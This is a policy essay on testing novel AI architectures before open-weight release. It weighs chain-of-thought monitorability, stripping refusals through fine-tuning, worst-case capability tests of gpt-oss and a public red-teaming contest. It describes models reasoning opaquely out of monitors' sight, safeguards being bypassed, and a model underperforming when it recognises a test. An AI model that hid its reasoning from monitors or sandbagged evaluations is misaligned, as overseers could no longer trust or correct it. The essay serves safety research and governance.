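The concern is that a new architecture could hide reasoning that a transformer would have to put partly into text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that information in a transformer moves only upwards through the layers, and that the model can bring a result back to the lower layers only by writing it down as a token. As a rough illustration, suppose a model has 60 layers and each performs one step of reasoning. A problem that takes 600 steps in sequence would then have to pass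 through written text at least nine times, and a monitor could read that text. A model that fed its internal state back to its first layer could do all 600 steps without writing anything.

This part of the argument applies mainly to designs that loop in this way, and possibly to diffusion models. Its implications for state-space and hybrid models are less clear. Engels and colleagues list Mamba among the architectures that can increase hidden reasoning, because of its running state. But refusals from such models still begin with the first token. To justify special tests of these refusals, someone would have to show that the running state itself causes failures.

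### Why the developer should look before release

A safety flaw found after release is harder to fix when the weights are public, even if the remedy is simple. Wang and colleagues propose a remedy that changes only the sampler, but people running their own copies of a model could ignore it or never hear of it. A remedy trained into the weights before release reaches everyone who downloads the model, though users could still remove it with some effort. Xie and colleagues trained one into LLaDA in about 12 minutes on two graphics processors.

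The developer also has information that outsiders may lack even after the weights are public, such as the training recipe and earlier versions of the model. Some checks can begin before training. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) defines a version of that measure that can be calculated from the architecture, the training recipe and the planned deployment. A developer could use it to drop a design before spending money on training.

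Developers should not be the only ones testing their models, since a company that has paid for a model has a reason to prefer reassuring results. It also has a reason to skip the tests if its competitors do. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, describes this as a coordination problem in which everyone might benefit if developers kept to designs with readable reasoning, but each developer fears losing business to a rival with a cheaper design. This is the best reason for a requirement instead of a voluntary norm, because under a common rule a careful developer would not fall behind merely because it had stopped to test.

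### Who asks for what

The diffusion researchers mostly ask their own field for better methods. Xie and colleagues want "architecture-aware" defences, and *A2D* describes safety training for diffusion models as "largely underexplored". Their work supports the claim that these models need different tests, but none of them proposes requiring developers to run such tests before release.

Korbak and colleagues, 41 authors including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recommend that developers of frontier models test how well people can monitor their models' reasoning, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. They suggest that developers explain in the model's documentation any decision to go ahead with a new architecture whose reasoning people cannot monitor. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes similar recommendations. Its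 *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises developers to prefer architectures that need visible reasoning, "all else equal", but allows other considerations to override this preference.

The subject became much more prominent in September 2026, after a news report that OpenAI had given Astra, a closed model, a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to follow. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports the reply from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the company is committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable. Pachocki also said that the depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of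 two of GPT-4's.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* followed on 10 September 2026. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, asks companies to report how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow, share evidence about monitorability, and publish a policy on designs that could make it worse. Outside experts would see the unredacted results and run their own experiments. Companies would repeat the exercise about every six months, and possibly whenever a new architecture greatly increased a model's opaque serial depth.

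Redwood's proposal is voluntary and applies only to general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. It covers internal prototypes but would exclude most small experimental releases, almost certainly including DiffusionGemma. Redwood is worried about powerful models that could hide what they are doing. A weak diffusion model that users can easily persuade to give harmful answers is a different problem, and someone could reasonably want tests for one problem but not the other.

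Researchers also disagree about which designs should cause concern. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) introduced the depth measure and suggested that the tokens a diffusion model produces on each pass could count as readable. Sheffield and colleagues are stricter and do not count blends of several tokens as readable, because such blends never appear in ordinary text. Read strictly, their rule would seem to give DiffusionGemma, which uses such blends, the higher of Engels and colleagues' two depth figures.

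No government, industry body or research organisation appears to have proposed a binding rule that a new architecture would trigger. The broader American proposals concern frontier developers or dangerous models in general. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would also place a duty of care on AI companies. A House bill would require outside audits and let the Commerce Department suspend a model's deployment in an emergency (Whitford, 2026, *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*). OpenAI has also asked Congress for mandatory rules, including capability tiers and evaluation before deployment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

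The EU comes closest to requiring architecture-specific tests. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) says that the Code of Practice asks signatories to report on monitorability in a filing to the AI Office, but only if they have models in the systemic-risk category.

### Disclosure, published tests or a condition of release

A requirement for architecture-specific tests could be weak, moderate or strong. Suppose a company is about to release an open-weight diffusion model that has passed the standard tests, but no one has run a test designed for diffusion models. That test would show that attacks succeed 40 per cent of the time.

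| Form | What the developer must do | What happens in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | State which architecture-specific tests it ran and which it did not | The company states that it ran none and releases the model. The 40 per cent rate stays unknown. |
| Middle | Run the tests and publish the results | The company publishes the 40 per cent rate and releases the model. |
| Strong | Pass the tests before release | The company cannot release the model until it has brought the rate below a set limit. |

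The weak form of the requirement would burden developers very little. It would also spare outsiders from having to interpret a developer's silence, as Casper and colleagues had to in their survey. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* takes this approach to models' written reasoning, arguing that developers should give outsiders access to it and disclose four indicators of how natural, faithful and useful to monitors it is. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four.

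Korbak and colleagues, Redwood and the Frontier Model Forum recommend something close to the middle form, though they propose it as a norm and apply it to reasoning instead of refusals. Engels and colleagues want their study of DiffusionGemma to set a precedent for similar audits when developers release new models with hidden reasoning. Published results would let a business that builds on the model add its own filters, and would embarrass a developer with a poor score. Attackers could also use them to find weak models, so a developer should publish how often attacks succeed but not the working attacks themselves.

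Only the strong form would stop a release. The closest proposals are in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, an online discussion about models that reason in internal numbers instead of words. One participant suggests that AI companies agree on a test for models to pass before internal use, and another wants an agreement about architecture as well. These are individuals' suggestions, and they concern use inside the companies rather than open-weight releases.

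Nobody can recall open weights, which supports the strong form most directly, because disclosure after release can't undo the release. But the strong form also needs much better tests than the others. A developer can publish a rough measurement and explain its faults, but if that measurement decides whether the company may release its product, every choice about the sampler, the number of attempts and the judge becomes a point of dispute.

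### The comparison with aviation

Anthropic has compared mandatory testing of AI models to the work of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes its proposal as an "FAA-style testing regime". Anthropic was arguing for testing in general, but the comparison also suits new architectures, because the FAA can set special conditions for an aircraft with an unusual feature that existing safety rules don't cover. It did this in 2007 for the lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787.

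The batteries failed in service anyway, and in January 2013 the FAA grounded the American 787 fleet until Boeing had changed the design. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from use after its release. Testing before release is therefore more important than it is for aircraft, but any failure the tests miss will also be harder to contain. A certificate would also be less useful than it is for aircraft. Airlines can't freely modify a certified aircraft, while anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model as soon as it is released, and the test results would then describe the original model rather than the modified one.

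Aviation regulators can also draw on decades of agreed methods. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a similar proposal from OpenAI for leaving the measurement methods, thresholds and assessor institutions mostly undeveloped. Researchers have yet to agree even on which part of a diffusion model's answer testers should focus on.

### The factual claims behind the case

The case for a requirement depends on these claims:

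1. Refusal training that works in autoregressive models protects diffusion models less well, at least for some inputs or samplers. If it carries over intact, the main reason for testing diffusion models separately disappears.
2. State-space and hybrid models also have safety failures that come from their design. If they don't, a requirement should leave them out.
3. The usual tests miss these failures. If a competent red team would find them anyway, a separate requirement adds paperwork and little else.
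4. Weak safeguards make a practical difference even though people can remove strong ones. This could be true if many people who would misuse a model will not go to the trouble of altering it, or if removal costs more than it appears to.
5. Testers can specify the tests well enough for a developer to know when it has finished. The weak form can do without this, but the strong form cannot.

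## The case for testing dangerous capability whatever the architecture

Architecture-specific tests of refusals are worth running only if refusals protect people. Many researchers who study open-weight models assume they don't, because somebody will remove the safeguards once the weights are public. These researchers think the developer should judge a release by the harm the model could do without safeguards. On this view, a new architecture matters only if it changes what the model can do. For example, the weapons risk from releasing a diffusion model depends on whether it can help someone build a weapon, regardless of how reliably it refuses.

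### Why refusals count for little

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, set out this view in detail. They work at Concordia AI and at Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models. They divide the people who might misuse a model into four groups: ordinary users, who don't change the weights; skilled developers with a single server; professional engineering teams; and organisations with resources comparable to the original developer's. Refusals may hold back the first group for a while. But if one team from the other groups strips the safeguards and uploads the altered copy, ordinary users can download that copy instead. Hundreds of such versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss have appeared since its release, according to Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

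A good refusal score can hide a dangerous ability. When OpenAI gave gpt-oss-120b a set of long questions about creating biological threats, the safety-trained model scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained it further in biology, the model scored above the expert baseline of about 20 per cent. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, the research organisation FAR.AI defines the "safety gap" as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with and without its safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that this gap widens as models get larger, so refusal tests would be most misleading for the largest models.

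Suppose a developer red-teams a new diffusion model, finds that 40 per cent of attacks succeed, and retrains it until only 2 per cent do. Someone who then fine-tunes the refusals away has the same model they would have had without the retraining. The retraining has not reduced the worst-case harm, but people may take the 2 per cent figure as evidence that the release is safe.

A safeguard that survives tampering can still lower a model's score on a dangerous capability test. For instance, if developers successfully filter dangerous material out of the training data, the model should score badly even after harmful fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues consider filtering one of the most durable defences, but it doesn't always work. OpenAI cut several of gpt-oss's biology datasets roughly in half and found no substantial effect on its biology scores.

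UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, concludes that auditors of open-weight models need full access to the weights. If they can only send requests and read the answers, they can't assess what a modified version would do.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The standard example of this approach is *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI published with gpt-oss in August 2025. The researchers asked how dangerous gpt-oss-120b could become in the hands of a capable attacker. OpenAI's safety policy tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The researchers tested biology and cybersecurity but left out self-improvement because the model was far from the company's "High" level there, and they thought modest further training was unlikely to change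 that. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The imagined attacker had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers played this role using OpenAI's own system for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. They first reduced the model's refusal rate on harmful requests to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities. They then trained one version with a web browser to be as good as possible at biology, and another with a computer terminal to be as good as possible at hacking exercises.

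OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below High. In biology, it also used the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking for comparison. If the altered gpt-oss stayed below o3, it was probably below High as well. If it stayed close to the open-weight models, releasing it would add little to what attackers already had.

| Test | What it measures | Expert baseline | Altered gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
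|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | Level with all three |
| Tacit Knowledge | Know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% | Below | One point above | Level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below | Above all three |

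The altered model answered biology questions very well, but experts were better at working out why an experiment had failed. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

In cybersecurity, the extra training improved the model's score on professional-level hacking challenges by less than the margin of error, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the model 3 points below o3. No model completed any of the five simulated network attacks unaided. Wallace and colleagues explain that the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. The researchers estimated that the model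 would need 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve three quarters of them.

### The decision to release, and the limits of the test

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either domain, even after harmful fine-tuning. OpenAI also judged that the release would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

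The second conclusion depended partly on timing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found the altered gpt-oss generally stronger. While the testing was under way, other companies released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which OpenAI found competitive with the altered gpt-oss. Those releases lowered the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss. Petropoulos and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, object that OpenAI measured its model against a changing baseline, under its own internal framework and without external oversight. Wallace and colleagues see the danger too, and advise developers to weigh absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

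The testing may also have missed some of what gpt-oss could do. The training dataset was fairly small and left out important skills, such as finding previously unknown flaws in real software, and the tools were simple. An attacker might gain more by training the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and some scores were noisy.

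The comparison with other open-weight models was biased in the opposite direction. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models for harm, so they underestimated what those models could do and probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. The finding that the release added little is therefore more secure than the finding that nobody could push gpt-oss to High.

Outsiders can't fully check the second finding. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before release, as did SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. OpenAI had asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, and did not ask METR whether it should release the model. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for High biological capability in advance, but did not say what they were. The review also excluded attackers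 with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and publishes the new weights for others to build on.

### Few published successors

According to Petropoulos and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, but without comparable evaluations. Thinking Machines' July 2026 study of Inkling is the clearest successor to the gpt-oss evaluations.

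Written policy has moved faster than published results. Tse and colleagues say developers should treat worst-case capability tests under harmful fine-tuning as "a necessary step for open-weight release". Z.AI helped write this recommendation, although Casper and colleagues found no tampering tests in the documentation for its earlier model GLM-4.5. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners for evaluation, then to other users through its own service, and finally as open weights. Tse and colleagues describe this sequence but do not report the results of any worst-case test of the model.

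### From a parent model to its descendant

Worst-case tests take a lot of computing and expert time, so developers have good reason to reuse the results. OpenAI did this in October 2025 with gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight models fine-tuned from gpt-oss to label content according to a policy the user supplies. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) argues that the worst-case results for gpt-oss also apply to the new models because the company added no biological or cybersecurity data.

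OpenAI did repeat the refusal tests, because people might use the new models as chatbots even though it advised against this. Most scores stayed close to those of gpt-oss, but some rose and others fell. On the harder set of conversations, the larger model's share of safe answers fell from 95.0 to 86.4 per cent where users expressed an intent to harm themselves, and from 89.8 to 82.8 per cent for threatening hate. Its score for protecting its hidden instructions rose from 83.2 to 99.3 per cent. Fine-tuning a model for an unrelated job can evidently change its refusal scores. A person in distress who talks to the released model depends on it to respond safely, which a worst-case test of biology and hacking does not measure.

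The argument for reusing the capability results can be put more exactly. Let C(M, b) be the greatest dangerous capability that anyone could get out of model M with a training budget b. If a developer makes a child model from a parent at a cost of d, then

C(child, b) ≤ C(parent, b + d).

Anyone who could improve the child model could also start from the parent model, repeat the steps that produced the child, and continue from there. If d is small and the developer adds no dangerous data, a thorough test of the parent should therefore roughly cover the child. This reasoning applies well to gpt-oss-safeguard.

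It fits less well if the developer also changes how the model generates text. The inequality still holds, but no test measures C itself. OpenAI measured how capable one training method could make a model that generates text from left to right. It did not try converting gpt-oss to diffusion, so its results don't set a firm upper limit on a converted model's capability. Conversion can also require much more training than a light fine-tune, possibly on new data, which makes d larger.

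DiffusionGemma scores lower than its parent in mathematics, which suggests that conversion reduces ability. For misuse, however, the added speed could matter more than the lost ability. If a converted gpt-oss were four times as fast and just as good at hacking, it could make those 367 attempts in the time the original needs for about 92.

A developer could reasonably reuse results from tests of the model's knowledge, since changing the order in which it generates text is unlikely to add information about pathogens. The developer should rerun tests that depend on planning, tools or repeated attempts, in every generation mode the weights allow, and use the highest score. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend that developers re-test the affected parts of an assessment after any material change to the architecture, training data, training methods, tools or form of release.

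### Models too dangerous to release openly

A worst-case test protects people only if some result would stop the release. Tse and colleagues propose three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards or trains the model for harm, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages, and in the red zone it should suspend the release. They also propose setting the danger threshold lower for open weights than for an online service, because a developer who publishes the weights gives up controls it would have over a service.

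CFG's *Beyond the binary* proposes granting openness in proportion to demonstrated safety. Most models could remain fully open. If a frontier model crossed a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank restricts access to medical data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a "sandbox", a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. If no arrangement made release safe, the model would be withheld. CFG wants government AI safety institutes to help set the thresholds. Like DeepSeek's tiers, the proposal has no separate category for new architectures.

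Such rules could affect ordinary releases fairly soon. Wallace and colleagues expect that if progress continues, even small open-weight models may reach High. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* puts Z.AI's GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models. CFG accepts that some models may eventually be too capable for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

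One company's restraint achieves little if a competitor publishes an equally capable model. CFG points out that in 2025 Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published an update of R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk directly, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous, but nobody outside the companies could tell without a shared threshold and test.

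### When training methods are immature

A worst-case test can reveal only what the testers' training methods draw out. OpenAI already had a reinforcement learning system that it used for its own reasoning models. Methods for diffusion models are less mature, partly because an answer's probability is harder to calculate. Reinforcement learning usually makes whole answers that earned a reward more probable. The trainer can calculate an answer's probability exactly for an autoregressive model, but normally has to estimate it for a diffusion model, which can reach the same answer by many routes. Anyone who later finds a better method can apply it to weights that the developer has already published.

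Suppose developers agree not to release a model that could score above 60 on a test of dangerous biology. A transformer and a diffusion model both score 55 after harmful fine-tuning. If the testers' methods bring out 95 per cent of the transformer's capability, the highest score it could reach is about 58. If they bring out only 75 per cent of the diffusion model's, it could reach about 73, and a model that should have failed has passed. These numbers are invented, but the problem exists even for familiar designs. Casper and colleagues warn that simple modifications can raise a model well above its advertised abilities, and that researchers poorly understand such "capability overhangs" in open-weight models.

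Red-teaming the model's refusals would not reveal the missing 18 points either, but better capability tests might. Testers can improve these tests for most new architectures. They can fine-tune the parent of a converted model with mature methods, and can run some converted models, including DiffusionGemma, from left to right. State-space and hybrid models still write one token at a time, so the usual way of calculating an answer's probability works for them too.

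Common techniques for recovering filtered knowledge have already worked on at least one unconventional design. Evo 2 is an open-weight model of DNA that combines convolutional layers, which process neighbouring positions together, with attention layers. Its developers filtered dangerous pathogens out of its training data, but CITP Blog's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that outside researchers found harmful knowledge could persist in the model and be recovered with standard methods.

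Attackers can also choose among models. If a new diffusion model is far behind the best open-weight transformers, most attackers would do better to use a transformer, even if the test missed some of the diffusion model's ability. The developer can allow for what the test may have missed by requiring a wider margin below the danger threshold than it would for a transformer.

These replies work least well for a large diffusion model that is close to the frontier and trained from scratch by a company. It has no parent to test, and a wide margin might rule out its release. Its developer could keep the weights private for some months and pay outside researchers to find better ways of training it. That would also be architecture-specific testing, but of the model's hidden abilities instead of its refusals.

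## The case for releasing first and testing in the open

Much of the published safety research on diffusion models began when someone downloaded a model without any contract or invitation from its developer. People who favour early release think new architectures should be examined this way. They argue that outsiders can study a design properly only if they have the weights, and that the first models of a new design are usually too weak to add much danger. They conclude that a developer should publish an experimental model while it is still weak, so that researchers understand the design before anyone builds a powerful version.

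### What researchers can do with the weights

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that several kinds of research on the security, safety and inner workings of models require access to the weights. Open weights also let other researchers repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies regularly retire closed models. The safeguards around a closed service can also make some studies impossible.

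The diffusion research described earlier fits this argument. Xie and colleagues retrained LLaDA to test their remedy, Wang and colleagues changed the sampler, and Asaria and colleagues logged the pass on which DiffusionGemma's sampler accepted each token. An ordinary online service would have given them only finished answers. The research also came quickly, with Wen and colleagues publishing their first results within a year of LLaDA's release.

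Kapoor and colleagues point out that researchers often need the training data as well as the weights, for instance to trace where a bias came from, and most developers of open models don't publish it. Some of the research could also happen before release, if the developer gave selected outsiders early access to the weights or to a sandbox like the one CFG proposes. But the developer would then choose the researchers, and would probably not pick a graduate student with an unusual idea.

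### The marginal-risk argument

The claim that early models add little danger relies on the idea of marginal risk, which Kapoor and colleagues developed into a six-step method in 2024. The table applies this method to an invented case in which a company wants to release a diffusion model that is faster than the best open-weight transformer but worse at finding flaws in software.

| Step | Answer in the example |
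|---|---|
| Identify the threat | A criminal group looks for software flaws to exploit |
| Existing risk | The group can already use scanning tools and the stronger transformer |
| Existing defences | Software companies scan their own code and pay people who report flaws |
| Evidence of marginal risk | The new model finds fewer flaws per attempt, but each attempt is cheaper |
| Ease of defending | Software companies can use the faster model too |
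| Uncertainty and assumptions | The testers may have missed some of the model's ability |

If attackers simply choose the most capable model they can get, the fourth step reduces to

added capability = max(N, B) − B,

where N is the new model's score on a dangerous task and B is the score of the best model already available. If B is 60, a new model that scores 40 adds nothing, and one that scores 65 adds 5. Most experimental architectures have been in the first position. DiffusionGemma, for example, is weaker than Gemma 4, which anyone can download, although the formula ignores its advantage in speed.

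Kapoor and colleagues examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had not completed all the steps. Those six could still have been right about the danger, but they had not shown that open models increased it. Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two risks themselves, and judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Open image models had made such images much easier to produce and could run on a phone.

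The method has since become common in release decisions. OpenAI used it for gpt-oss, and DeepSeek and Thinking Machines also compare their models with existing open-weight ones. But the 2024 finding by Kapoor and colleagues, who knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find software flaws, is out of date. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that by July 2026, UK AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that closed models had by then broken into other companies' systems during training.

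This progress has given attackers much better alternatives to a weak experimental model, which strengthens the case for releasing one. But a model that beats those alternatives would be close to the frontier, so the case for releasing it is now weaker.

Two limits of the method matter particularly for new architectures. Kapoor and colleagues say it does not cover "unknown unknowns", or risks nobody has thought of, and these are the main reason for testing an unfamiliar design. It also covers only deliberate misuse, so it leaves out harm to ordinary users, such as customers of a business that runs its helpline on a weak but fast diffusion model.

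### Monitoring instead of restriction

The US government took a similar position in 2024. President Biden's executive order on AI required the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to report on open-weight models. In July, NTIA (2024) advised the government to watch for risks but not to restrict the open models then available. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions at that time, but also did not show that they would never be justified.

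NTIA's *Recommendations* call for the government to collect evidence about open models, compare it with thresholds set in advance for each risk, and act if the marginal risks substantially outweigh the benefits. The agency wanted officials to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. Closed models would give early warning of what open models could soon do.

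NTIA wanted the government to set criteria for which powerful models should be tested before release, and to publish the results where possible. It also listed architecture among ten factors for officials to consider when deciding which models to monitor. Requiring developers to disclose their architecture-specific tests would fit this advice quite well, but blocking releases would require much stronger evidence of harm.

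The early-warning system works less well for new architectures. Officials can learn from a closed transformer what an open diffusion model might eventually be able to do, but not how the diffusion model's refusals will fail. If the first large model of a new design is open, officials have no closed example to learn from. NTIA also conceded that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might arrive only after models with the dangerous abilities exist.

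By 2026, UK AISI estimated that the time to prepare for cybersecurity risks had shrunk to four to seven months. The Trump administration had also begun to organise testing, but initially left out open models. In June, the president signed an order that lets the government examine certain models during the 30 days before release. The White House showed AI companies a testing framework on 4 August. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, and developers submit them voluntarily. Open-weight models could face review later if their abilities increase sharply.

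The exemption may not have lasted. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) described reports that the White House was preparing to include powerful open-weight models in its testing framework. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A small experimental model would almost certainly fall outside the framework with or without the exemption.

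### OpenAI's contest

The largest organised example of testing after release is a contest that OpenAI opened on 5 August 2025, the day it published gpt-oss. OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new weaknesses in gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two gpt-oss models, which can run on most desktop and laptop computers, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OpenAI was interested in problems such as deception, misuse of tools, and deliberate underperformance when a model recognises a test.

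The contest drew over 5,900 participants and more than 600 entries, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). MCML, a German research centre, had a member on one of the top 20 teams. That team studied weaknesses in safeguards that rely on a model's own reasoning. The judges chose ten winning entries, and 15 teams presented their work at a closing workshop.

*Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, by a participant who writes online as ndurner, describes some of the results. One team got past the model's rules about whose instructions take priority, then examined the model's internal activity to work out why, which it could do only because it had the weights. The same weakness turned up in o4-mini, a closed commercial model from OpenAI. This is good evidence for open research, because studying a small open model revealed a flaw in one that outsiders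 could not inspect. ndurner's own project found ways past the safeguards, leaks of information from documents supplied to the model, and signs that the model underperformed when it recognised a test.

OpenAI does not appear to have published an overall report on the contest. Individual teams wrote up their findings, but there are no public figures on how many weaknesses were new, how serious they were or how many OpenAI fixed, so it is hard to judge how much the contest improved safety. At the start of the contest, Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, had asked OpenAI to explain how it would rank the findings and whether they would lead to changes.

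The contest is also weak evidence for releasing a model before testing it. OpenAI had already run its worst-case capability tests, so the public search added to private testing instead of replacing it. And gpt-oss is a left-to-right transformer from one of the best-known companies in the field. A diffusion model from a small laboratory would attract fewer volunteers, and the laboratory probably could not offer half a million dollars in prizes.

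### Who would pay for the tests

Many new architectures, including LLaDA and Mamba-2, come out of academic research. Some testing costs, such as writing the tests, hiring people to run them and reporting the results, stay much the same however small the model is. Suppose, for illustration, that these come to $50,000. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at 2024 prices, so the tests would have added less than 1 per cent. For a university group that spends $100,000 on training, they would add 50 per cent. A group that wanted to publish five variants of a design might have to pay these costs several times.

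Kapoor and colleagues warn that some proposed rules would impose high compliance costs on open developers, and say governments should adopt such rules only with enough justification. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics think extra scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, in which rules meant to improve safety protect the largest companies from competitors.

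An exemption for less capable models would remove most of this burden. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and welcomes industry proposals to exempt weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities. But a rule triggered by architecture would apply to many small models because their designs are unusual, and exempting them would leave very few of the models the rule was written for. The burden argument is therefore stronger against architecture-specific tests than against capability tests, unless someone other than the developer pays or the tests are very cheap.

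### Competition with Chinese models

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a much lower price. The Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories, and American technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories warn that "premature restrictions" on open models could stifle competition or drive innovation overseas. They include Google, NVIDIA and AI21 Labs, which developed DiffusionGemma, Nemotron and Jamba respectively.

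About 80 per cent of start-ups that use open models depend on Chinese ones, according to an estimate by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz cited in Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). Hedlin argues that if American developers stopped releasing open models, Chinese models would spread further and the United States would lose the chance to distribute better safeguards through its own releases. On this view, an American testing rule could make the world less safe even if every American model passed the tests.

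This is a strong argument against a ban, which the signatories mainly wanted to prevent, but a weaker one against testing. Businesses choose Chinese models largely for price and performance, and a few weeks of tests on an experimental diffusion model would not change either much. The letter also lists red-teaming and rigorous evaluation among the benefits of openness. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests making access to the American market depend on safety tests for every model, wherever it comes from. That would remove much of the disadvantage to American companies, although it could not stop people from downloading a foreign model privately.

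China's policy could also change. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that President Xi Jinping called in a July 2026 speech for openness but also for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance the two. DeepSeek has since introduced its own approval process for open releases, so American companies would not be alone in checking a model before publishing it.

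For new architectures, the stronger objection to an American rule is that it would not cover many of the models. LLaDA came from China, so an American requirement would not have applied to its release.

### When a flaw turns up too late

Amodei's main objection to relying on openness is that nobody can withdraw the weights after release, even if an outside researcher finds a serious flaw a month later. Amodei also doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, an attacker with a capable enough model might produce a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence could take years to develop and distribute.

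People who favour early release accept that copies are permanent. The signatories of the July letter say so, and Kapoor and colleagues list permanence among the defining features of open models. Supporters of early release argue that permanence matters only if the copies add risk. A permanent copy of a weak model gives attackers little, and what researchers learn from it can protect users of later, stronger models. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, also favour making society more resilient over restricting what companies release. For example, if software companies fix flaws in their products faster, a hacking model does less damage whether it is open or closed.

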